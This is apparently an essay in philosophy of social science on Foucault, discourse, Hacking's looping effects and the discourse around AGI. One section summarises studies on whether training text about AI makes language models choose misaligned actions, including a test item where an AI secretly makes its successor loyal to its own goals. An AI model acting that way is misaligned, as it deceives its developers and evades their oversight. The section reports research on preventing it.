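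Something can become something and still not exist, without contradiction, if "exist" means existing with a fixed nature, whatever anybody does. It is sensible to deny that the economy exists in this sense. Foucault's list also includes disease, without comment, but denying that disease exists in this sense is much harder, since smallpox killed people whatever their doctors counted as true. In a 1984 interview, which the editors of the 1978 lectures quote, he complained that people had taken him to say that madness doesn't exist. He said the problem was the reverse, and that he had asked how madness, under its various definitions, found a place in institutions that made it a mental illness. Veyne can therefore claim Foucault's support for the strong reading in 1978 and 1979, but not consistently afterwards.

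### Stones, footballs and earthquakes

The political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe took the strong reading further. In *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985) they rebuilt socialist theory around a concept of discourse that owed a good deal to Foucault. In their best-known example, an earthquake happens whatever anybody thinks or wants, but whether the people it strikes face a natural phenomenon or the anger of God depends on discourse.

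In 1987 the British Marxist Norman Geras attacked the book in the *New Left Review*, calling its position a "shame-faced idealism". His main argument was that if discourse makes objects what they are, then no reality exists before discourse, and anything nobody has ever spoken, written or thought about does not exist.

Laclau and Mouffe, in *Post-Marxism Without Apologies*, replied that Geras had confused the existence of an object with its being, or what it is. A stone exists independently of social relations, but whether it is a projectile, a hammer or something to admire depends on what people do with it. Kicking a round object in the street and kicking a ball in a match may be the same physical act, but the object is a football only because of the rules of the game, which also make the person a player.

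Laclau and Mouffe added that Geras had mistaken discourse for speech, writing and thought. When a bricklayer asks a workmate for a brick and then adds it to the wall, only the request is linguistic, but both acts are part of building the wall. Laclau and Mouffe use "discourse" for the whole meaningful activity, including the bricks.

Laclau and Mouffe win the exchange on this point, because Geras's argument requires their view to imply that unmentioned objects don't exist, and it doesn't. They then extend their argument from footballs to nature. If there were no human beings, they say, the objects we call stones would still be there, but they would not be "stones", because there would be no mineralogy and no language to classify them. They likewise regard atomic theory as one way of classifying certain objects, which people may later conceive differently. They think the idea of a truth about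 what something is, outside every context, is nonsensical.

If the inverted commas around "stones" mean only that without speakers nobody would *call* anything a stone, Geras could accept the point. To disagree with him, Laclau and Mouffe need the "being" of a stone to include more than its name and its uses, for instance its hardness and its mass. The football example doesn't support this, because the rules of the game make the object a football but don't make it round. Their mountain example counts against it. They write that a mountain can be protection from an enemy, a destination for tourists or a source of minerals, and that it can be all these because it exists. But existence alone doesn't explain why a mountain gives cover, since a pond also exists and an army can't shelter behind it. The mountain gives cover because it is high and solid, and it had those properties before any soldiers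 arrived.

Geras had also complained that the book found discursive conditions for everything but never asked what made discourse possible. Laclau and Mouffe called this question meaningless, like asking a materialist what makes matter possible. But their discourse includes bricklayers, who need lungs and air, and one can ask how a planet came to have such creatures on it. The comparison with matter works only if discourse is as fundamental as matter, which Geras disputed.

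### Registers, censuses and buildings

Bacchi and Bonham (2014) argue in *Reclaiming discursive practices as an analytic focus* that much of the dispute about language and reality rests on a misunderstanding of Foucault. Scholars in several fields use "discursive practice" to mean the use of language. In Bacchi and Bonham's reading, Foucault's "discourse" refers to knowledge, and discursive practices are the ways a body of knowledge operates. These practices involve things and bodies as much as words.

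Bacchi and Bonham give the example of a population pyramid, the diagram that shows how many people of each age and sex live in a country. To draw one, statisticians need registers of births and deaths, records of border crossings and a census, along with the offices and staff that these require. The diagram helps to form further objects, such as fertility rates and age cohorts, that officials can then make claims about. Bacchi and Bonham also cite a 1977 interview in which somebody pressed Foucault on where discourse ends and institutions begin. He mentioned the architect Gabriel's plan for the Military School in Paris and the school as built, and said he didn't think it very important to decide which was discourse and which was institution.

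This view answers the charge that Foucault believed words create the world. It also explains why people can't abolish an object like the fertility rate just by talking differently, since they would have to close the registry offices too. But a material practice can still record something it did not make. A registrar enters a child's death in a physical ledger, for example, but the child died before he made the entry.

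Bacchi and Bonham would resist that last step. They criticise the political theorist Susan Hekman for treating Foucault's histories as a deeper understanding of a reality that already exists. Hekman fears that if theorists treat language as the source of everything, the charge of relativism will leave groups such as women without a defence. Bacchi and Bonham reply that politics always helps produce "the real", and that people gain power by claiming access to something "out there", beyond politics.

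It often does, as nineteenth-century psychiatrists found in court. But people with little power make the same kind of claim. When miners insist that dust is ruining their lungs and the company's doctors deny it, the miners are appealing to a fact that holds whatever the doctors say. Such appeals can serve the powerful or the weak, and their political effects don't settle whether there is anything outside discourse to appeal to.

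### Realists who keep the histories

The British philosopher Roy Bhaskar founded critical realism, a philosophy of science, in the 1970s. He distinguished the things scientists study from their theories about them, and he thought it a fallacy to turn questions about what exists into questions about what people can know. Some of his followers have nevertheless tried to use Foucault's work. Ismael Al-Amoudi, in *Redrawing Foucault's Social Ontology* (2007), argued that Foucault's studies of power can be read as consistent with a critical realist view of society.

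Dave Elder-Vass, a British social theorist, deals more directly with discourse. In *The Reality of Social Construction* (2012) he accepts that people construct institutions and that discourse has real effects, but he denies that everything is constructed. He treats the rules of a discourse as norms about what people may say and how they may say it. These norms get their force from "norm circles", groups of people who endorse a norm and enforce it on one another. Such groups resemble the teachers, colleagues and judges on whom Tiisala's defence of Foucault's rules depends.

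This is a causal claim, and a historian could adopt it without changing the account of how theft became a medical matter. Foucault, however, would have had to give up his aim of describing rules without tracing them to what groups of speakers are committed to, because Elder-Vass traces them to those commitments.

In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), the American philosopher Paul Boghossian attacks the view that all facts are constructed, which he finds mainly in Nelson Goodman, Hilary Putnam and Richard Rorty. Laclau and Mouffe quote Rorty with approval when they dismiss relativism as a false problem. Boghossian points out that mountains and dinosaurs existed before people, so it is hard to see how people could have created facts about them. He also argues that it is part of the concept of an electron that we did not make electrons. And if facts depended on what communities construct, one community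 could make it a fact that the earth is flat while another made it a fact that the same earth is round.

His most useful argument here addresses a comparison that constructivists often make, in which concepts cut up the world as a pastry cutter cuts dough. The cutter needs dough, and the dough must have some properties that the cutter did not give it, so at least some facts are not constructed. This is awkward for Veyne, because the matter he calls faceless contains molecules in particular arrangements. Laclau and Mouffe could rightly reply that nobody can describe the dough without using concepts, but it doesn't follow that the dough depends on the description.

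However, Boghossian's argument proves only that some facts are independent of us, without establishing which ones. Foucault rarely wrote about objects like dinosaurs or electrons. The criminal impulse and the delinquent are different in kind, so a reader could accept everything in *Fear of Knowledge* and still agree with Veyne about them.

### A bacterium, a banknote and a diagnosis

The German physician Robert Koch announced in 1882 that he had found the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. The conceptual claim is true of this bacterium, since earlier doctors, who talked of consumption, could not have asked whether a patient's sputum contained it. Even the causal claim is true to a small extent, because doctors who prescribe antibiotics carelessly help resistant strains spread.

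The constitutive claim fails. In the 1970s French scientists examined the mummy of the pharaoh Ramses II and concluded that he had probably died of tuberculosis. The French sociologist Bruno Latour objected that this was as anachronistic as saying he had died from machine-gun fire, because the bacillus had no real existence before Koch. Boghossian cites the remark as a plain case of fact-construction. The comparison is a bad one because people had to invent machine guns, whereas the bacillus could grow in human lungs before anyone had identified it. An Egyptian physician may have thought he was treating an affliction sent by a god, and Laclau and Mouffe would be right to call that a different object of discourse, but his belief made no difference to what was growing in the patient's chest.

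The constitutive claim is true of money. A banknote is paper or plastic with ink on it, and it is money because people accept it in payment and a central bank backs it. Realists, including Boghossian, accept this. In a 2001 essay, he used money as an obvious example of something that could not have existed without societies.

Money depends on a practice, though, much more than on a theory. People who paid one another in cowrie shells had money whether or not they had an economist's concept of it. Nobody can decide the facts about money at will, either. A forged note that passes through ten shops is still a forgery, and prices can rise for years before anyone understands why. Veyne's flock-people is like money in this way. It depended on how emperors ruled, and it was real enough that a citizen could get free bread by belonging to it.

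A psychiatric diagnosis is harder to place because it involves both a status and a condition. The current American manual of mental disorders requires at least five of nine symptoms, lasting two weeks, for a major depressive episode. A woman who has had them for thirteen days is not yet a case. A committee chose the two weeks, so her status depends on the committee, and a new edition could change it overnight without any change in her. Veyne retells an example of Leibniz's that fits this well: a man travelling in India becomes a widower at the moment his wife dies at home, although he feels nothing and won't hear of it for months. The woman's sleeplessness is another matter, because no committee gave it to her. (Whether a diagnosis can go on to change the person who receives it is a causal question.)

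The question remains whether the symptoms belong together for some reason other than that doctors grouped them. In 1822 the French physician Antoine Bayle described asylum patients who had delusions of grandeur and gradually became paralysed and demented. Doctors came to call the condition general paralysis of the insane. In 1913 Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore, working in New York, reported finding the bacterium of syphilis in the brains of patients who had died of it. This answers Veyne's question about fingerprints, because there was a reason to look at these patients' nerve cells that the asylum had not created.

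Veyne could reply that general paralysis then stopped being madness and became an infection. That would save his thesis by narrowing it to the claim that nothing unites all the conditions people have called madness. A realist can agree with this, since such a broad category may well be an accident of how societies dealt with difficult people. Veyne would no longer be claiming that the particular conditions in the category have no unity of their own.

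The two sides disagree about whether the world outside discourse has divisions of its own, which a classification can match or miss. They agree that concepts have a history and that practices are part of what makes something money, and they disagree little about causes. Veyne's faceless matter and Laclau and Mouffe's bare existence have no such divisions, but the bacillus is strong evidence that some exist. It doesn't follow that every diagnosis matches one. Esquirol's homicidal monomania appeared in Paris within a few years of Bayle's paralysis, and doctors later dropped it without finding any common cause. Both were respectable objects of the same psychiatric discourse, and nobody in 1830 could have worked out from even a complete description of its rules which of them was caused by a bacterium.

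## Classifications that change what they classify

The bacterium behind general paralysis damages the brain in the same way whatever doctors call the disease. But a patient who learns her diagnosis may change because of it, and if enough patients change, doctors may have to revise the diagnosis. Ian Hacking, from whom Davidson took the term "style of reasoning", called this the *looping effect*. By studying it, he kept the causal part of Foucault's claim in a form that historians can check against case records.

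Hacking introduced the idea in "Making Up People", a talk he gave in 1983 and published in 1986. One of his examples is the *garçon de café*, the French waiter whom Jean-Paul Sartre described as playing at being a waiter. As Fellows explains in *Making Up a Mimic* (2023), someone serving fries at a McDonald's in Alberta could put on the same performance and still not be a *garçon de café*, because being one is possible only in a certain time and place. Hacking later called the study of such possibilities "historical ontology". The term comes from Foucault, according to *Gloves are like multiple personality* (2003), a Times Higher Education review of Hacking's book *Historical Ontology*.

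Foucault had also supplied a model for this kind of study. In a 1982 newspaper review of a book on Greek homosexuality, he distinguished having sexual relations with someone of one's own sex from loving someone of one's own sex with a particular awareness of oneself. Hacking takes him to mean that ancient Athens had plenty of same-sex acts, and elaborate rules about them, but no homosexuals as a kind of person. Hacking adds that the name and the people it describes go on affecting each other. For example, doctors defined "the homosexual" in the nineteenth century, and the gay liberation movement later took control of the definition.

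Hacking's view is more limited than Veyne's. He thinks only that some kinds of people come into being together with their classification. Nietzsche had written that far more depends on what things are called than on what they are, and Hacking replied that his own sense of reality was too strong for him to accept this.

### One turn of the loop

Hacking's best-known case is multiple personality, a diagnosis for patients who seem to have two or more separate personalities, or "alters". Doctors discussed similar cases in the nineteenth century, then largely forgot them until a few sensational ones revived the subject around 1970. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2007) names five things that interact in such a case: the classification, the people it covers, institutions, experts, and whatever the experts and the public take to be knowledge.

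Suppose that in the mid-1970s a woman sees a psychiatrist because her moods change suddenly and she can't remember parts of her week. Ten years earlier he might have called her depressed. Now he has read about multiple personality, so he offers her its vocabulary and asks whether anybody else inside her would like to speak. Hacking points out that patients who would once have had mood swings could now "switch" to a persecuting alter that took control. The diagnosis gives the woman a much more specific way to behave, and she need not be pretending when she behaves that way.

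Her psychiatrist describes the case at a conference, and other patients appear on television talk shows. Psychiatrists look for a cause and settle on forgotten sexual abuse in early childhood. Therapists then draw out further alters as part of the treatment, and patients recover the memories that the theory predicts. Hacking thinks the theory was crude, but that doesn't mean any particular patient's memory was false.

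The symptoms of multiple personality changed as the diagnosis spread. Fellows, drawing on Hacking's book *Rewriting the Soul* (1995), reports that after a film about a patient known as Eve, who had three personalities, most new patients had three as well. After a book and a film about Sybil, who had sixteen, the average jumped to sixteen. Psychiatrists added the larger number to the standard picture of the disorder and came to expect it in new patients. In 1983 Hacking said confidently that multiples would never have their own bars, as gay people did, but in 1991 he visited one. Psychiatrists have since renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder. They no longer expect patients to arrive with a set of quite distinct personalities, and patients have stopped doing so.

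Supporters of the diagnosis could reply that these patients had existed all along and doctors had learned to recognise them. This might explain why there were more diagnoses, but not why the number of alters followed the films. Even so, the evidence is only historical, because nobody assigned similar patients at random to believing and sceptical doctors. Hacking recalls a doctor in Ontario who asked one such patient for her health insurance card and told her that he was treating the person on the card and nobody else. Hacking thinks a patient convinced by this doctor would probably have become a very different kind of person from one treated by a believer, which is plausible but impossible to check.

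Hacking separates two claims that people tend to confuse. The first is that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985. The second is that in 1955 nobody could live as a multiple, thinking of herself that way and dealing with her family and employer accordingly, but by 1985 people could. He believes both but relies only on the second, which sceptics and enthusiasts can both accept.

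Hacking says there were plainly autistic children before 1943, when the psychiatrist Leo Kanner introduced the diagnosis, and he thinks the condition almost certainly has biological causes. But nobody could live as a "high-functioning" autistic adult until some diagnosed children had grown up with more language and social skill than anyone expected. These adults changed the concept of autism, and others who had never been diagnosed then recognised themselves in it. A classification can therefore change people even when the condition it names already existed.

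### Marijuana, dogs and microbes

Hacking's best-known statement of the position, *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), distinguishes *interactive kinds*, whose members respond to how people classify them, from *indifferent kinds*, whose members do not. A woman who learns that officials regard her as a "woman refugee" may act accordingly, whereas a quark is not aware of being classified. Hacking concluded that natural scientists study stationary targets and social scientists study moving ones. *Capricious Kinds* (2020) describes him as one of the last defenders of the view that the human sciences need a fundamentally different approach from the natural sciences.

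Hacking had argued that this feedback prevents kinds of people from being natural kinds like gold and tigers. Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, answers that classifications change plants and animals too. The law classifies marijuana as illegal, so people grow it in attics and wardrobes, which changes how the plants look. Breeders have reshaped sheep and pigs by breeding from animals that judges named best in show.

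Hacking's answer was that people, unlike plants, are aware of how others describe them. Cooper accepts this difference but doubts that it is fundamental. She points out that only bacteria respond to antibiotics, yet nobody concludes that kinds of bacteria are not natural kinds. A change caused by an idea is also still a real change. A woman who diets to match a fashionable ideal really loses weight, whereas the first Miss World looks plump in old photographs only because viewers' ideas of thinness have changed. The symptoms of multiple personality really change too, as the dieter's weight does. Cooper says that after patients with animal personalities appeared on chat shows, other patients started barking.

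Hacking also argued, more ambitiously, that a new description makes new actions *logically* possible. He relied on the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that an action is intentional only "under a description". Somebody making dinner may intend to cook but not to get in his flatmates' way, although the same movements do both. If descriptions have to be words, nobody could have intended to act as a multiple before the words existed. Cooper replies that by a description Anscombe meant an aspect of the action, which need not have a name. A caveman without language could bang flints together intending to make a fire but not to make a noise. Words are logically necessary only for a few acts, such as promising and marrying. In other cases a description can at most cause an action, by suggesting behaviour that people would hardly think of otherwise. On balance her correction helps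 Hacking, because researchers can look for evidence that a description caused people to act differently.

In *Interactive Kinds*, Khalidi (2010) disputes the other half of the distinction, the claim that only human kinds are interactive. He divides the loop into two arcs. In the first, people classify something and treat it accordingly, and it changes. In the second, the change leads them to revise the classification. For example, people picked out the tamer wolves and bred from them, and after many generations the animals were so different that people needed new concepts, such as the golden retriever. The animals didn't have to understand any of this. Khalidi thinks awareness makes a loop faster but isn't necessary, and he finds support in Hacking's own work, where some patients take on the symptoms without knowing the theory behind them.

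Hacking had considered a similar case in 1986. He wrote that doctors can affect tuberculosis bacilli by poisoning them with a vaccine but not by describing them, because "it is the vaccine that kills, not our words". Khalidi replies that words alone don't change patients either, since a diagnosis has no effect until somebody uses it, in a clinic or on television. He is right, but his example of dogs is weaker than it seems. On one theory he mentions, domestication began when wolves scavenged near human settlements, and the tamest might have done well there whether or not anybody had classified them. His case is stronger for the later breeds, which people selected deliberately.

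Khalidi concludes that interactive kinds depend on minds without being subjective. Physicists can make the element roentgenium because somebody first conceived of it, but its atoms are not imaginary. Khalidi also cites the philosopher Ron Mallon, who found that looping sometimes makes a kind more stable instead of changing it. For instance, a patient who learns the official symptoms and then displays them gives doctors no reason to revise their list.

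By 2007 Hacking had abandoned the distinction himself, though not for Cooper's reasons. He had decided that there are no natural kinds, and so no clear class to contrast with human kinds. He thought Cooper had missed the root of the problem, which was that neither class is defined sharply enough for anyone to say whether the two are distinct. He still believed in the interactions but no longer thought that the kinds involved form a class of their own. After this revision, whether something belongs to an interactive kind matters less than whether a particular classification changes it, how, and by how much.

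### Training on text about AI

Fellows (2023) argues that AI systems belong to indifferent kinds, and that their makers have designed them to pass for interactive ones. The systems neither know nor care what people call them, she says, and she sees no sign that they change their behaviour in response. But she also describes how talk about machines affects them through the people who build them. When Apple launched its digital assistant Siri in 2011, people on social media immediately compared it to Skynet, the computer that sets out to destroy humanity in the *Terminator* films. According to the account Fellows follows, Apple knew about such fears and gave Siri a female persona and a deferential manner to calm them.

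Descriptions of AI can affect language models more directly. A language model is a program that learns to predict text. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of writing (pretraining), then train it further to act as an assistant (post-training). The pretraining text includes news about AI, research papers on how an AI system might deceive its makers, and novels in which computers turn on people. A model trained on these texts may behave like the AIs they describe when a developer instructs it to act as an AI. Researchers call this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment", where *misaligned* behaviour is, roughly, behaviour that goes against what a system's developers or users intend.

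In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four models and varying the text about AI that each received. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The first model was trained on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The list flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, and they filled the gap by repeating other documents. The third and fourth models were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which other language models wrote as news articles, research papers, lectures and stories. In each document an AI has to choose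 between a misaligned action and an aligned one, and it takes the misaligned action in the third model's documents and the aligned action in the fourth's.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, in secret, to its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, which came mainly from articles. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates before any post-training:

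| Text about AI in the training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The fourth model's result is the most striking, especially because it extends to the textbook questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. On one set of questions, the added documents raised the third model's rate of misaligned choices only to about half, which is what random guessing would produce. They made no difference on the other set.

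The second model is the best test of the effect of what people have actually written about AI, since the researchers only removed text. Its lower rates suggest this writing makes models' answers worse. But the blocklist removed neutral and hopeful writing about AI along with the alarming kind, so the result doesn't show whether predictions of disaster were responsible.

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first chose the misaligned action in 34% of the article questions and the fourth in 9%. The third model chose it less often than the first, the opposite of what a self-fulfilling prophecy would produce. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training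 to correct. Adding the bad examples later in training did produce a lasting increase in misaligned answers.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. Choosing between two written answers is a simple test, and models of this size can't carry out the long tasks that would make a better one. The post-training left out reinforcement learning (training by reward), which leading developers now use. The researchers also couldn't afford to repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance.

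### Larger models and conflicting examples

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same synthetic documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs and another on the same number about misbehaving ones. A third copy received neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

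On the questions from the earlier experiment, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. In a wider set of chat tests, the two copies trained on the documents scored about the same on all but two tests, and both did at least as well as the third copy. On one of those two, the copy trained on documents about *misbehaving* AIs did better. In tests where the model had to carry out tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

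These findings count heavily against a simple self-fulfilling prophecy. If texts with opposite messages have much the same effect, the message can't be the cause. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment more salient to the model. In that case, discourse about AI would still affect the model's behaviour, but through its topic rather than its predictions.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues used rules instead of predictions. They invented a trading port where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to ships' runs, and trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that ignores price. Then they gave it 8,192 sample assignments in which the charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the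 charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the samples to favour the cheaper crew over the charter's choice, the rate fell to 13%.

The two versions of the model remained similar in conversation. Both could recite the charter, and they said about equally often that they preferred following rules to making a profit. A model can evidently reproduce a discourse fluently while its decisions follow something else, so interviewing it would be a poor way to find out how a body of text has changed it.

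Other results from 2026 are more favourable. Baines and colleagues report, in their survey of related work, that researchers at Anthropic trained models on documents about the company's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. This improved the models' behaviour on new tasks, and the effect could persist through reinforcement learning. Another group found that similar training helped, but less so when a model had to resist active pressure.

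### Causes of behaviour and objects of discourse

Together, the experiments support the claim that text about AI can change the behavior of models trained on it. In one respect this evidence is better than Hacking's evidence about multiple personality, because the researchers chose which text each model was trained on. But the effect may be small, fade with further training or go in an unexpected direction.

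None of this requires the models to be aware of anything. Training adjusts a model's parameters until it predicts the documents better, and the new parameters produce different answers. Fellows may be right that the systems neither know nor care what people call them, but the results would be the same. Khalidi's view that awareness isn't necessary therefore fits this case better than Hacking's early position. The contrast between vaccine and words also doesn't hold here, because developers apply words to a language model. It still holds for some other AI systems, such as a program trained only on X-rays, which is no more affected by what people write about AI than a bacillus is.

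The experiments cover only the first part of Khalidi's loop. For the second part to occur, people would have to change how they describe AI because of how these models behaved, and developers would have to train later models on the new descriptions. This could easily happen, since *Alignment Pretraining* is a text about misaligned AI and may end up in training data. But none of these studies tracked the process across generations of models.

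These results don't support the further claim that discourse forms the object "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Nobody would call a model with 6.9 billion parameters an AGI, and a change in its answers doesn't settle what would count as one. Discourse could form AGI in Foucault's sense, as something to name and argue about, without affecting how any machine behaves. People were already arguing about AGI years before anyone could train a large language model on what they wrote.

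## Artificial general intelligence as an object of discourse

People are still arguing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with broad abilities at about human level, whereas the psychiatrists Foucault wrote about had been dead for a century. Anyone who describes the argument about AGI has to use its vocabulary, so Foucault's warning that we cannot describe our own archive, the rules from within which we speak, applies. He also thought that no one could describe a past society's archive completely. He thought archaeology works best on the recent past, but even there he did not expect to learn "the face that we will have in the future".

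### What one can describe from inside

Foucault's warning covers the whole archive, of which talk about AGI is a small part. He also suggests that a description should come as close as possible to the rules that govern it. A discourse in progress leaves dated charters, contracts and test results. From these one can learn who defined AGI, for what purpose, and who adopted the definition, but not which of these arrangements will last. It is also hard to say what the discourse excludes, because the person describing it may be unable to think of what it leaves out. A historian of 1840s medicine can at least compare it with what doctors thought later.

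The sociologist Adrian Mackenzie attempted an archaeology of a current practice, machine learning, in *Machine Learners: Archaeology of a Data Practice* (2017). Machine learning is the craft of making programs that adjust themselves to data. Mackenzie followed the operations its practitioners repeat, such as turning records into rows of numbers, fitting a function to them and counting its errors. By "machine learners" he meant people as well as programs, and he wrote code himself to write about it. He therefore did not rely on the detachment that Dreyfus and Rabinow had said an archaeologist could not have. One can't study AGI in quite the same way, because there is no agreed example to work with, but one can study how people define it.

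The dates, scores and contract terms are published facts, but the journalists and computer scientists who have recorded the history of AGI do not use Foucault's headings of settings, authorities and schemes. Placing the facts under those headings and explaining how they connect is an application of his method, which a reader can reject while still accepting the facts.

### From a conference paper to a company mission

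According to Kahn's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026), the phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in 1997, in a paper that Mark Gubrud, a graduate student at the University of Maryland, gave at a nanotechnology conference. Gubrud meant machines that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in almost any operation. He was writing about international security, so he cared most about whether a machine could take a person's place. Hardly anyone noticed the paper, so a new phrase was evidently not enough to form an object of discourse.

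In the early 2000s the computer scientist Ben Goertzel was planning a book with Cassio Pennachin and others, and wanted a name for systems that could handle many kinds of problem. He considered "real AI" and "strong AI". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel and Pennachin's volume came out under that title in 2007.

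Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, describes the term "artificial general intelligence" as a reaction within AI research to projects such as Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Some researchers saw a machine that could only play chess and thought their field had lost sight of its original goal, so narrowness became a fault that needed explaining. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, calls the term "a pejorative" because it also divided her colleagues into those with a serious aim and those without one. Some of the supposedly frivolous work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped the field advance.

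Legg then took the phrase into business, where it appeared on the front page of DeepMind's first business plan in 2010. OpenAI, founded in 2015, also made AGI its mission. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and omits the reasonable degree of self-understanding that Goertzel's definition had required. In a company, the most visible distinction is between work that an employer must pay people to do and work that a machine could do instead.

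Definitions of AGI also stopped requiring physical skills. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. According to Mitchell, definitions dropped the physical requirement when it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. So the object changed partly because robots could not do tasks such as folding laundry, which was a technical limit rather than a rule of discourse.

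Financial markets have become another setting in which people can look for AGI, and they can do so without examining a model. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports the economist Basil Halperin's view that AGI would show up in real interest rates (rates after inflation). By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth should raise them by about a point. Rates had risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but the release of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 hardly moved them.

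### Who may say that it has arrived

Under Webb's two conditions, an authority of delimitation must be able to delimit the object, and others must take up its delimitations. For several years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft required someone to meet both conditions.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Press reports at the time said that OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the later history of this arrangement. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract with so much money at stake. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported, from documents OpenAI had given investors, that a 2023 agreement contained a more concrete test, under which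 OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems were able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant could have applied much of this test without knowing what the systems did, although people could still dispute whether the systems were "able to generate" those profits.

In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced new terms, under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until AGI, Microsoft would have exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its cloud service, Azure, would have the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to other software developers. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or after 2030, whichever came first. Only its rights to models and products had a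 fixed term, which ran through 2032 whatever the panel decided. The panel could therefore have ended the revenue payments by agreeing that a machine was intelligent enough, much as a nineteenth-century doctor's opinion could affect a criminal sentence.

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the procedure for verifying it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement, the latest terms the companies have made public. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor a panel. Willison and the news site The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in force. They inferred this from a summary of the contract, but the inference is strong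 because nothing in the published terms still depends on AGI. For six months, the statement "The panel has verified AGI" would have had definite legal consequences. It now belongs to the recent past, the period Foucault recommended analysing.

Makers of benchmarks (standard tests for AI) are another kind of authority. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the researcher François Chollet began. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, quoted praise from the foundation's Greg Kamradt. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he thought the company had reached AGI but left them to decide for themselves. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Huang had sold OpenAI the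 chips and was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. OpenAI's official account did not use the term "AGI".

The foundation whose test has "AGI" in its name said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports. The critic Gary Marcus accused Huang of deciding a scientific question "by corporate fiat". The consultancy Forrester then announced in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that AGI had arrived, at the lowest of four stages it had defined a year earlier.

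None of these bodies meets Webb's conditions very well. Many people could repeat Huang's announcement, but no court or regulator had to act on it, and no contract gave it effect. ARC Prize comes closest because laboratories want its scores, and it used that position to withhold the AGI label. Nineteenth-century medicine had legal and government recognition, whereas AGI has no regulator to certify it, and the one arrangement that would have supplied a certifier ended before anyone used it.

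### Levels and percentages

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a table that separates narrow systems from general ones and ranks their performance from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that a competent system would match the middle of the range of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an expert one the 90th percentile. The researchers rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI, equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, and had not moved any system up to competent AGI when they updated the paper in 2025. Two people could still place the same model on different levels without either making a mistake because, as Scientific American notes, the researchers did not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks make a system general or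 how to measure human skill.

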